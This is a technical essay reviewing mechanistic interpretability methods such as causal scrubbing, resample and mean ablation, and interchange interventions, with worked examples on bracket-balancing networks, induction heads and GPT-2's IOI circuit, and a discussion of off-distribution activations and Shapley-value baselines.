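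The first test was a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Redwood Research had already studied it by other means and had three claims about how it works. The first is that only three attention heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before its partner opens. The second claim is about how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, and the third is about how head 2.1 does.

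| Claims in the explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| First | 93% |
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

Each added claim permits more replacements, so the explanation can fail in more ways. With all the claims included, a single run combines activations from up to 51 inputs. Adding only the second claim lowers the score by 5 points and adding only the third lowers it by 9, but adding both lowers it by 21, more than the sum of the two.

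These percentages make the results look better than the losses do. With all three claims, the loss was 1.22, against 0.0003 for the original network. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that gave every sequence a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only 0.57. The formula would give that constant guess a score of about 87%, higher than two of the four results. Scores are this high because the network is extremely confident, which makes its loss very large when the labels are shuffled. Confidence also increases the scrubbed network's loss on each mistake, so a loss above that of a constant guess doesn't mean that the explanation is worthless, though a score of 72% is still far from a nearly complete account.

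The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an induction head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes "Smith" a more likely prediction. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and copies a value from wherever they match. In the standard account, the key encodes the preceding token, while the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position.

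Redwood Research tested this account on a two-layer model, using web text in which induction was likely to help, and it recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let the query and the value depend on the first layer's output at their own positions. They also made a special case of three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised account recovered 86% of the loss.

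The low first score showed that a popular explanation was incomplete, and the researchers doubt that informal checks would have led them to such a precise new explanation. But part of the rise from 35% to 86% was to be expected, because the revisions let more information through. This rules out some replacements, so the network tends to stay closer to its original behaviour. A higher score is therefore an improvement only if the explanation hasn't become much vaguer.

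### Predicting a change or predicting no change

Suppose the base input to the adding network is (1, 2, 3). An interchange intervention can take the activation at $L$ from (4, 5, 6), and the predicted output is then 12. Causal scrubbing can take it only from inputs whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), so the output should still be 6.

Scrubbing therefore uses the explanation only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and never compares the network's answer with the explanation's answer. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $D$, suppose a researcher writes that $D$ checks whether neither number exceeds 3. This is the opposite of the truth, but it sorts the inputs into the same two groups, so scrubbing makes the same swaps and gives the same score. An interchange intervention would expose the mistake, because the predicted answers would all be wrong.

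Causal scrubbing tests the explanation as a whole and randomizes everything the explanation leaves out, whereas an interchange intervention runs the rest of the network on the base input. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) concludes that each of the approaches it compares accepts some explanations that another rejects.

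Both methods give the researcher less freedom in choosing the replacement value, because the explanation determines what a swap should do. But the researcher still chooses the dataset and how to draw the network's graph. Redwood Research permits any redrawing that computes the same function. For example, to test a claim about one direction in an activation, a researcher can split the activation into the component along that direction and the remainder, then resample the remainder freely. This flexibility makes many claims testable, but two researchers who draw the same network differently can end up with different replacements.

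### What causal scrubbing can miss

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits, and they tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order of adding them. Explanations equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew with the number of intermediate sums that an explanation got wrong. This shows that the method can rank explanations correctly, although it can also accept false ones.

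In a comment on this work, Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, suggests thinking of it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average result unchanged. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but the hypothesis can still be false when the prediction holds.

Scrubbing can accept a wrong label when two features are correlated. Suppose that in some dataset the first number exceeds 3 exactly when it is even. "Exceeds 3" and "is even" then sort the inputs into the same groups, so scrubbing gives the same result whichever label the researcher assigns to $A$. Redwood Research warns that a strong correlation is enough for a wrong label to pass. To distinguish the two features, the researcher has to find or construct inputs on which they differ.

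The dataset may also lack the inputs that a swap requires. Suppose an explanation permits a swap only between texts that have the same first name at three specific positions and the same surname at three others. Probably only one text on the web has any given combination, so the algorithm can only replace the activation with itself, which tests nothing. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the algorithm requires exact matches and two inputs rarely have the same value. Redwood Research calls this requirement inconsistent, because researchers accept explanations that preserve performance only approximately. A method that generates suitable inputs would solve the problem of missing inputs, and Redwood Research has experimented with a version of scrubbing that permits approximate swaps.

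Errors can also cancel out in the average. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, a program should add up a list whose last number is either −1 or +1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A false explanation leaves out the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random. In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces +1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct. In another quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half, the error stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

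Scheurer and colleagues recommend comparing the outputs on each input, which would catch this. Redwood Research prefers the average because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation of why a network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce noise. One commenter objects that something with no net effect on this dataset might help or harm the network on another, so a researcher who wants to predict how the network will generalize needs to know about it. This objection seems right, but the average is still a reasonable measure for a claim about average loss on one dataset, provided that nobody takes a high score as proof of the mechanism.

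Another remedy is to search for the most damaging swaps the hypothesis permits instead of averaging over random ones. In the adding example, always replacing −1 with +1 would reveal the mistake. In a reply, the team behind the example agrees that this would avoid cancellation, but expects researchers to learn less from the worst case about how wrong an explanation is.

### Shlegeris's verdict

Shlegeris later reviewed the method in a comment on Redwood Research's article. He calls it a solid intellectual contribution and still considers its measure the most reasonable one by a wide margin, but he thinks its main achievement was to produce negative results. Induction heads turned out to be more complicated than many people had claimed, and the results on the IOI task were mediocre. Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of these findings, and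 he is glad it did.

He gives several reasons why few others adopted the method. It's somewhat annoying to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and people in the field care too little about whether explanations are accurate. He thinks the explanations really are bad. He doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and he would rather judge techniques by whether they help with practical tasks.

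One commenter agrees that low scores discouraged adoption but thinks Shlegeris understates how much the method has been used. The commenter had checked explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), and they held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. All these networks are small, so the results don't contradict Shlegeris's main claim. Another commenter asks whether his pessimism extends to circuits that identify which parts of a model do a task without saying what each part computes. The answer is that Shlegeris probably meant explanations a person can fully understand, which leaves open whether such circuits are achievable.

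Shlegeris disagrees with the complaint that scrubbing is too strict. If an explanation implies that certain swaps don't matter and they turn out to matter, he doesn't see how the explanation could be true. This is hard to dispute if the explanation is taken literally. But a researcher who says that a head checks the order of brackets usually means that it does so on real sequences, and may have no view about how the network would handle activations from 51 sequences at once. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher is wrong about how the network normally works, or only that the network performs badly when activations from different sequences are mixed.

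## Does resampling keep the network in states it actually visits?

A causal scrubbing run that mixes activations from 51 bracket sequences almost certainly puts the network in a state it never reached in training. Yet researchers often choose resampling to avoid unfamiliar states. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) calls resample ablation "the most realistic and well-supported" of the three usual baselines. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a network that finds formulas to fit data, uses resampled and mean activations to avoid the shifts that zeros and noise cause. Descriptions of causal scrubbing also conflict. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, write that it resamples to keep its tests on-distribution, but Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately take the network off its natural distribution.

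Resampling gives the replaced component a value it takes on a real input, but the network as a whole can still end up in a mixed state that no single input produces.

Suppose components $A$ and $B$ always agree, and each outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Resampling $A$ alone still gives it an ordinary value, but $A$ now disagrees with $B$ in half of the runs. If the next step computes $A - B$, the result in the intact network is always 0, so the two components together contribute nothing. After resampling, the result is +2 or −2 in half of the runs, so $A$ looks important. Zero and mean ablation don't solve this problem, because both set $A$ to 0, which makes the difference +1 or −1 in every run.

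Something similar probably happens when the resampled head 9.9 promotes "David" in a text about Mary and John while head 9.6 still promotes "John". Little in GPT-2 small's training would have taught it to handle a copied name that appears nowhere in the text.

### Why a draw can't be both independent and natural

Let $R$ stand for the activations that the intervention leaves alone and that the network computes without using $A$, such as those of other heads in the same layer. On real inputs, $A$ and $R$ have some joint distribution $P(A, R)$. An independent draw replaces it with $P(A)\,P(R)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

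$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A,R)\,\|\,P(A)\,P(R)\big) = I(A;R),$$

where $I(A;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much $R$ reveals about $A$. It is zero only if $A$ and $R$ are statistically independent. In the example, $B$ reveals $A$ completely, which makes the mutual information 1 bit.

A researcher could repair the joint distribution by drawing the replacement $\tilde{A}$ from the values that $A$ takes on inputs with the same $R$. The pair $(\tilde{A}, R)$ then has exactly the distribution it has in the intact network. But $R$ comes from the base input $X$, so the replacement now carries information about $X$. The amount is

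$$I(\tilde{A};X) = I(\tilde{A};R) = I(A;R).$$

The first equality holds because the draw depends on $X$ only through $R$, which is a function of $X$. The second holds because the draw restores the natural joint distribution. The amount of information that leaks back in therefore equals the mismatch that the independent draw caused.

This applies to every total ablation. Total ablation requires $I(\tilde{A};X) = 0$, while a natural joint distribution requires $I(\tilde{A};X)$ to be at least $I(A;R)$. A method can meet both requirements only if $A$ was already independent of $R$.

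In the example, drawing $A$ to match $B$ always returns the original value, so the ablation does nothing. A compromise is to draw a replacement that matches $B$ in, say, 75% of runs. The two components then disagree in 25% of runs, compared with 50% under independent resampling, and the replacement carries about 0.19 bits of information about the input, compared with 1 bit when it always matches. However, the experimenter has to choose the percentage.

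What $R$ includes matters just as much. If $R$ contains everything the network uses to calculate $A$, then $R$ determines $A$ and a conditional draw can never change it, so the researcher has to condition on less. This difficulty is common because, as Li and Janson note, the values of internal components are often deterministically related. They think counterfactual ablation is so widely used mainly because keeping most of the prompt the same prevents the replacement from conflicting with the rest of the network, although this also makes the ablation only partial.

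Replacing all the activations at one layer avoids conflicts between resampled and original activations. If a researcher replaces the whole residual stream after layer 8, at every position, with its value on the source input, the later layers receive a state the network actually visits. But they then compute exactly what they would on the source input, so the output is $M(x')$ and reveals nothing about individual components. Resampling a few related components from the same source input keeps them consistent with one another, but they can still conflict with the activations that weren't resampled.

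### States that never occur and states that occur too often

Resampling can break the relation between two components without creating new states. Suppose $A$ and $B$ agree on 90% of inputs. Resampling $A$ raises the rate of disagreement from 10% to 50%, but training has already shaped how the network responds to disagreement, so no single run puts it in a new kind of state. The average over runs still gives far too much weight to an unusual case. If the components always agree, however, half of the resampled runs put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

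Grant and colleagues define divergence as leaving the set of natural states, so the 90% example wouldn't count as divergence. Their main measurement, the earth mover's distance, makes this distinction less sharply. It is the average distance points must move to turn one collection of activations into another. Resampling $A$ gives a distance of 1 when the components always agree and 0.8 when they agree 90% of the time. These distances are close, although only the first case involves states the network never visits. Grant and colleagues also report measures that depend less on frequency, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation.

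How often swaps create new states depends on the shape of the set of natural activations. Grant and colleagues start with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source input and the second from the base input. If the source activation is offset from the centre by $(u_1, u_2)$ and the base activation by $(v_1, v_2)$, the new point lies at a distance of

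$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

from the centre. With a source offset of $(r, 0)$ and a base offset of $(0, r)$, both activations are on the edge of the disc and the new one is at $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is $r\sqrt{2}$, about 41% beyond the edge.

Swapping in one coordinate of an activation from another input is more likely to produce a state the network never visits when the coordinates are tightly related. If activations with two coordinates are spread evenly over a disc and the inputs are paired at random, only about 9% of swaps land outside the disc. If the activations instead lie on a thin ring at the edge of the disc, nearly every swap misses the ring.

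Grant and colleagues then prove that swaps never leave a set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. This is because a series of swaps can take each coordinate from a different natural activation and so build any combination. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The proof also works if each "coordinate" is the whole activation of an attention head, so it covers resampling heads as well as neurons.

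Resampling can keep the network in states it actually visits even when the features involved are not statistically independent. For example, if two binary features $A$ and $B$ agree 90% of the time but all four combinations of their values occur, swapping in a value of $A$ from another input creates no new combinations, though it changes how often each one occurs.

### Measurements in real models

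Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first takes the difference between the average activations of two conditions and adds it to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. For all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. They add that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

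None of the three methods is resample ablation of a whole component. Distributed alignment search comes closest because it takes part of an activation from another input, but training chooses the direction that is replaced. The other two, adding an average difference and using a reconstruction, don't use another input's activation. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how far resampling whole attention heads takes a network from its natural states. The proof shows that unnatural states are possible, and the close relations between components make them likely, but how often they occur in practice is an open question.

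It wouldn't be especially hard to measure whether resampling keeps the network in states it visits. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies models made by merging other models' weights, measures how far its intervention moves the network's state relative to the natural variation between prompts. The shift was 0.06 to 0.13 of that variation in early layers and at most 0.60 in late ones. Resampling takes a component's new value from another prompt, so the component moves by a typical difference between prompts, though one head makes up only part of the residual stream.

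The measurement would have to cover several components together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, compares each replaced activation with the natural distribution of the same component and flags values too far from the average. A resampled activation comes from that distribution, so it is flagged no more often than an ordinary one. In the example with $A$ and $B$, checking each component separately would never detect the disagreement.

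### When an unfamiliar state does harm

Unfamiliar states don't always affect the conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later calculations. Suppose the step after $A$ and $B$ computes $A^2 + B$ instead of $A - B$. Resampling $A$ still creates combinations that never otherwise occur, but squaring removes the sign of $A$, so the output stays the same. The experiment correctly shows that the network doesn't use the sign.

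A small network that Grant and colleagues built shows how things can go wrong. It takes four numbers $h_1$ to $h_4$ and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1 computes $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$.
- Unit 2 computes $h_2 - 0.5$.
- Unit 3 computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$.

The network answers "class A" if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B also has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give a sum of 0. Unit 3 outputs 0 on all four.

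Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations. Both answers change to class A, as expected if this difference represents the class. But when the original activations are (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. They call this a hidden pathway.

Resampling can activate the same unit. Replacing the first number of (0, 1, 1, 0) with the first number of (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Unit 3 then outputs 1 and the total score is 2, four times the highest natural score. If the four natural activations are equally common, resampling $h_1$ gives 16 equally likely combinations of base and source, and 2 of them produce unnatural activations. One is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the other is (1, 0, 1, 1), which does not activate unit 3 but still gives a score of 0.75, also above the natural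 range.

A harmful change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, class C, and a number that represents context. After their intervention, the network answers class A when this number is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the active hidden unit helps change the answer to class C, which the network never gives without the intervention when the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this error. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much divergence interventions cause and testing them in different contexts.

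They also stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A divergence that doesn't affect a network's answer may still affect an intermediate layer, so it could invalidate a claim about that layer while being harmless to a claim about the answer.

### Components that cancel

The subtraction example is a simple case of what Grant and colleagues call balanced subspaces, parts of an activation that vary but always cancel out. They think these are unlikely in practice, at least with exact cancellation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found approximate cancellation in the features that sparse autoencoders learn from real language models.

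In many of these models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variation along a single direction. Autoencoders tend to rebuild this direction from dozens of features, each of which also points partly in other directions. Those other parts largely cancel when the features are active together. Delisle and Tan set individual features to zero, which breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the parts outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features. Removing only those parts left the dominant direction intact, which suggests that the damage came mainly from breaking the cancellation.

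Cancellation between features distorted the ranking of features by importance. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another autoencoder trained on the same data. Delisle and Tan used zero ablation, but resampling one feature alone would also disrupt the cancellation, because the others would keep their values from the original input. This shows that a component can score high because of its relation with other components. It doesn't prove that attention heads cancel in the same way, because features are a human-made redescription of the network.

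### Dormant directions

Resampling is more likely to put the network in states it doesn't actually visit when the component is a direction that a researcher chose by optimization. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping the value along such a direction can change the output as predicted even though the network doesn't use that direction for the task.

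Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Given $x$, it computes three hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first hidden unit isn't connected to the output, so changing it has no effect. The second is dormant, meaning it's constant on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

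A researcher could combine the first two units into one direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and swap along it from a source input of 3 to a base input of 1. The natural activation on the base input is (1, 0, 1), and the swap turns it into (2, 1, 1). The output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, as it would be if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the combined direction transfers that difference to the dormant unit, which then takes a value it never takes naturally.

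The position along the combined direction is natural, because it comes from a real input. The state becomes unnatural when that position is combined with the rest of the base activation. Resampling the whole hidden layer would give (3, 0, 3), a natural state. Whether resampling keeps a layer in natural states therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the layer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, a part of the layer that processes each position separately, for a direction the model uses to determine whether the name it should predict comes first or second in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues trained the direction so that swapping the activations' component along it between prompts with the names in opposite orders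 would change the model's answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part of it that can't | 0% |

Swapping the entire activation slightly helped the model, which fits the earlier finding that the MLP isn't important here, but swapping a single direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the output, so the remaining part was not carrying the signal by itself. The swap also moved the MLP's output outside its natural range.

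The search had many ways to find such a direction, because at least three quarters of the MLP's hidden dimensions can't affect its output. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs between components that communicate. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the same checks. Intervening along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part that can't affect later layers.

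Liu and Chen note that other researchers dispute how common the illusion is in practice. In experiments that help answer this question, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing the right pronoun.

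They first tested whether distance from the nearest natural activations can detect interventions that get the right answer through a planted pathway. They measured detection with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Their two nearest-neighbour measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, worse than guessing, and at most 0.62 on either task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that worked properly.

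Liu and Chen's own detector forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their natural ranges. In the hardest test, the planted pathway changed 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only their combination was unnatural. The detector's score on this mixed state, in the strict sense, fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also uses which activations occur together did better in most cases but was still close to guessing on the pronoun task in two models.

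The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on verb forms when the researchers barred a search from using the directions that carry the real signal. But this check examines neurons one at a time, so it would miss unusual combinations of individually ordinary values, which are the main concern with resampling.

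### Training swaps to stay natural

One remedy is to train the intervention to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues do this for distributed alignment search. They find natural inputs with the combination of variable values that a swap should produce, average their activations to get a target $h$, and penalize the altered activation $\hat{h}$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h).$$

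The penalty is small if $\hat{h}$ is close to the target and points in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding this penalty to the usual training objective with a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers also tried a version that applies only to the directions that matter for the answer, using artificial data with ten classes. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly from 0.997 to 0.9988. They then trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 trained sets of directions, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy on the new classes, and divergence explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

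Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't rule out active hidden pathways. Their method adjusts which directions to swap, so it can't help with ordinary resample ablation, where a researcher resamples a whole head from a random input and there is nothing to adjust. It also needs a hypothesis about which variables the activation contains.

### The same dispute in feature attribution

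Researchers who explain predictions by a model's inputs have argued about this choice for years. Many use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features according to how much each one changes the prediction when it joins the others, averaged over all orders of joining. To calculate them, a researcher has to decide what values the missing features take. If $S$ is the set of features present and $\bar{S}$ the set of missing ones, the two main options are

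$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version draws the missing features without regard to those present, as resample ablation does for components, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match the features present.

The conditional and marginal versions of Shapley values can each look wrong in some cases. Let $A$ and $B$ be input features that always agree, and suppose both are +1. If the model returns $A$ and ignores $B$, the conditional version gives each feature 0.5, because knowing $B$ reveals $A$. The marginal version gives 1 to $A$ and 0 to $B$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses the objection that conditional values can credit a feature that doesn't affect the model's output.

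If the model returns $A - B$, its output on real data is always 0, because $A$ and $B are always equal there. The conditional version assigns 0 to both features, but the marginal version assigns +1 to $A$ and −1 to $B$ because it runs the model on inputs where they differ. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that marginal values require running a model on inputs outside its training distribution.

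*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the main positions on marginal and conditional Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for nearly all purposes because they think conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because marginal ones can give implausibly large scores to closely correlated features. Frye and colleagues want to restrict the calculation to realistic combinations of features. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) argues that the conditional approach is fundamentally unsound in causal terms.

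*Local Additive Feature Attribution* matches marginal values to the question of how the model would respond to a forced change, and conditional values to the question of how much a feature helps to predict the output on real data. This is more convincing than calling one version better, because in both examples each version gives the correct answer to its own question.

The causal argument for independent draws is stronger inside a network than for input features. Researchers may not know whether one input feature causes another in the world, but they can see exactly which activations a network uses to compute which others. If no later calculation uses $B$, then $B$ should get no credit, however it is related to other activations. But the objection to unrealistic combinations is also stronger inside a network, because one component's activation may fully determine another's.

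### Could a generative model supply the replacement?

Conditional draws are hard to make from a dataset because few or no inputs share the exact activations the researcher wants to keep. A model that learned the distribution of activations could generate suitable replacements.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on a billion residual-stream activations from Llama language models. They compared generated and real activations by Fréchet distance, which is lower for more similar distributions. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for their largest diffusion model, 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and 0.22 for another set of real activations. The gap between the diffusion model and real activations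 was larger for a language model with 8 billion parameters, where the diffusion model scored 5.93 and real activations scored 2.60.

Generative models of activations can't yet supply the samples that resample ablation would need. They generate a complete activation at one position, mostly for a single middle layer, without conditioning on anything. A residual-stream activation is the sum of many components' outputs, so one head's contribution can't be recovered from it. A suitable model would have to learn the joint distribution of all the heads' outputs, then sample one head's output given the others.

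Other recent models take a written description as their condition. *UniSteer* (2026) generates activations that fit the description. The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) starts from the original activation and gradually changes it, so the result still depends on the base input. Both are designed to steer a model's behaviour, where keeping some of the original information is useful.

Luo and colleagues also use their diffusion model to repair activations that an intervention has moved too far. They add noise and let the model remove it, which brings the activation closer to natural ones. This made steered text more fluent for the same strength of effect. But the repair could undo an ablation. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ always agree, both start at +1, and resampling changes $A$ to −1. The nearest natural states are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Moving to (+1, +1) restores the information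 the researcher wanted to remove, and moving to (−1, −1) changes $B$, which the researcher wanted to leave alone.

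## Which inputs should the replacement activations come from?

The source input must differ from the base input in something the component responds to, or resample ablation can't show that the component matters. If every possible source input shares some property with the base input, the replacement activation carries the same information about that property as the original, so the ablation doesn't test whether that information matters.

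Miller and colleagues give the rule that resampling deletes only what varies across the source distribution. This rule holds when base and source inputs come from the same distribution. When they don't, a fact can be constant among the source inputs and still be false of the base input. In an IOI prompt, for example, one name always appears twice. If the source inputs are similar sentences with three different names, the replacement activations carry the information that no name repeats, which overwrites the information that one does.

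Let $v(x)$ be the value of some fact about the input $x$, and let $Q(v)$ be the share of source inputs for which the fact has the value $v$. An independent draw then changes the fact with probability

$$\Pr\big[v(X') \neq v(x)\big] = 1 - Q\big(v(x)\big).$$

If no replacement prompt differs from the base prompt on a fact, the ablation can't detect whether the component carries that fact, and if all of them differ, every draw overwrites it. Most facts fall in between. For example, if the 15 IOI templates are equally common, a random IOI prompt has a different template from the base prompt in 14 of 15 draws, or 93%.

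### Four sources for one prompt

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", an attention head might signal only that a name comes next. Whether this head appears to matter depends on the source inputs.

| Source inputs | Does the head appear to matter? | Total or partial ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Other IOI prompts | No | Total |
| The same prompt with three unrelated names | No | Partial |
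| Any text in which a name comes next | No | Total if all base inputs are IOI prompts |
| General web text | Yes | Total |

Since a name is due at the end of every IOI prompt, resampling the head from other IOI prompts changes nothing.

An example with three unrelated names is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the apple to". Wang and colleagues created prompts like this because other IOI prompts would have left too much useful information in place, such as the fact that a name repeats. The algorithm they attribute to GPT-2 small relies on that repetition. It finds all the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition, but a name still comes next, so the imaginary head still appears to do nothing. This ablation is therefore partial, as is any ablation that uses a paired counterfactual.

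The same three-name prompts can also give a total ablation if the researcher draws one at random, regardless of the base input's template. Mean ablation, in turn, can be partial. When Wang and colleagues knocked out heads, they averaged activations over three-name prompts with the same template as the base prompt, so that each position kept its grammatical role. Their average therefore depends on the base prompt's template, which makes the ablation partial by Li and Janson's definition.

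Causal scrubbing takes replacement activations from texts that agree with the base input on a hypothesized feature. Here the hypothesis would be that the head carries only whether a name comes next. If so, the ablation should have no effect, so finding none isn't evidence that the head is unimportant. As in other scrubbing runs, the ablation is total only if the feature has the same value for every base input, as it does when they are all IOI prompts.

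A name comes next only occasionally in general web text, so most draws remove the head's signal and the head appears to matter. This result is easy to interpret because the imaginary head carries only one piece of information. A real head usually carries several, and a random web page differs from the prompt in nearly all of them, so a drop in performance wouldn't show which missing piece caused it.

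The researcher is really choosing a joint distribution of base and source inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make this explicit. If $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, their importance score for a component $A$ is

$$\mu_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,Y(M_A(x, A(x'))) - Y(M(x))\,\big],$$

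where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of pairs. Changing $\mathcal{D}$ changes the quantity itself, so a larger sample can't make two researchers agree if they pair their inputs differently. Single pairs from one distribution already disagree a good deal. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean.

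### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation method. They came to this view partly because the scores of published circuits changed greatly with the method. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a tool called Tracr compiled a short program directly into its weights. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of previous characters that are the letter x.

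In this network, one connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the network uses it only for the position of each token. The third token is in third place in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact, and a circuit for the task can be correct under resample ablation without the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so a circuit must include the connection to be correct under that ablation.

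Conmy and colleagues (2023) had used this network and another compiled one to test three automatic methods of finding circuits. They counted a connection as part of the true circuit if the network needed it under zero ablation. But the methods used resampling or an approximation of it, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead counted the connections that the network needed under resampling, and adjusted two of the methods to ablate connections rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

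For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to pick the right name when a name comes next.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that every clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation. The commenter recommended zero ablation for finding out what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. To find out what typically happens over some distribution, they recommended averaging the results over resampled activations, which mean ablation approximates. For the worst case, they recommended looking for the most damaging replacement. A member of the team agreed about zero ablation and said that this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task".

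Miller and colleagues warn that choosing an ablation also chooses a task. The commenter differs mainly in wanting to choose the question first and derive the ablation from it. That order is safer, because a researcher who starts with a familiar ablation may never notice which question they are answering. But more than one ablation can suit a clear question. Someone else in the same discussion objected that a mean over web text should work as well as zero for including whatever makes the model produce a name, and the team accepted this. Researchers can therefore use "mean ablation" to answer either of the two questions about IOI, depending on the dataset they use to compute the mean.

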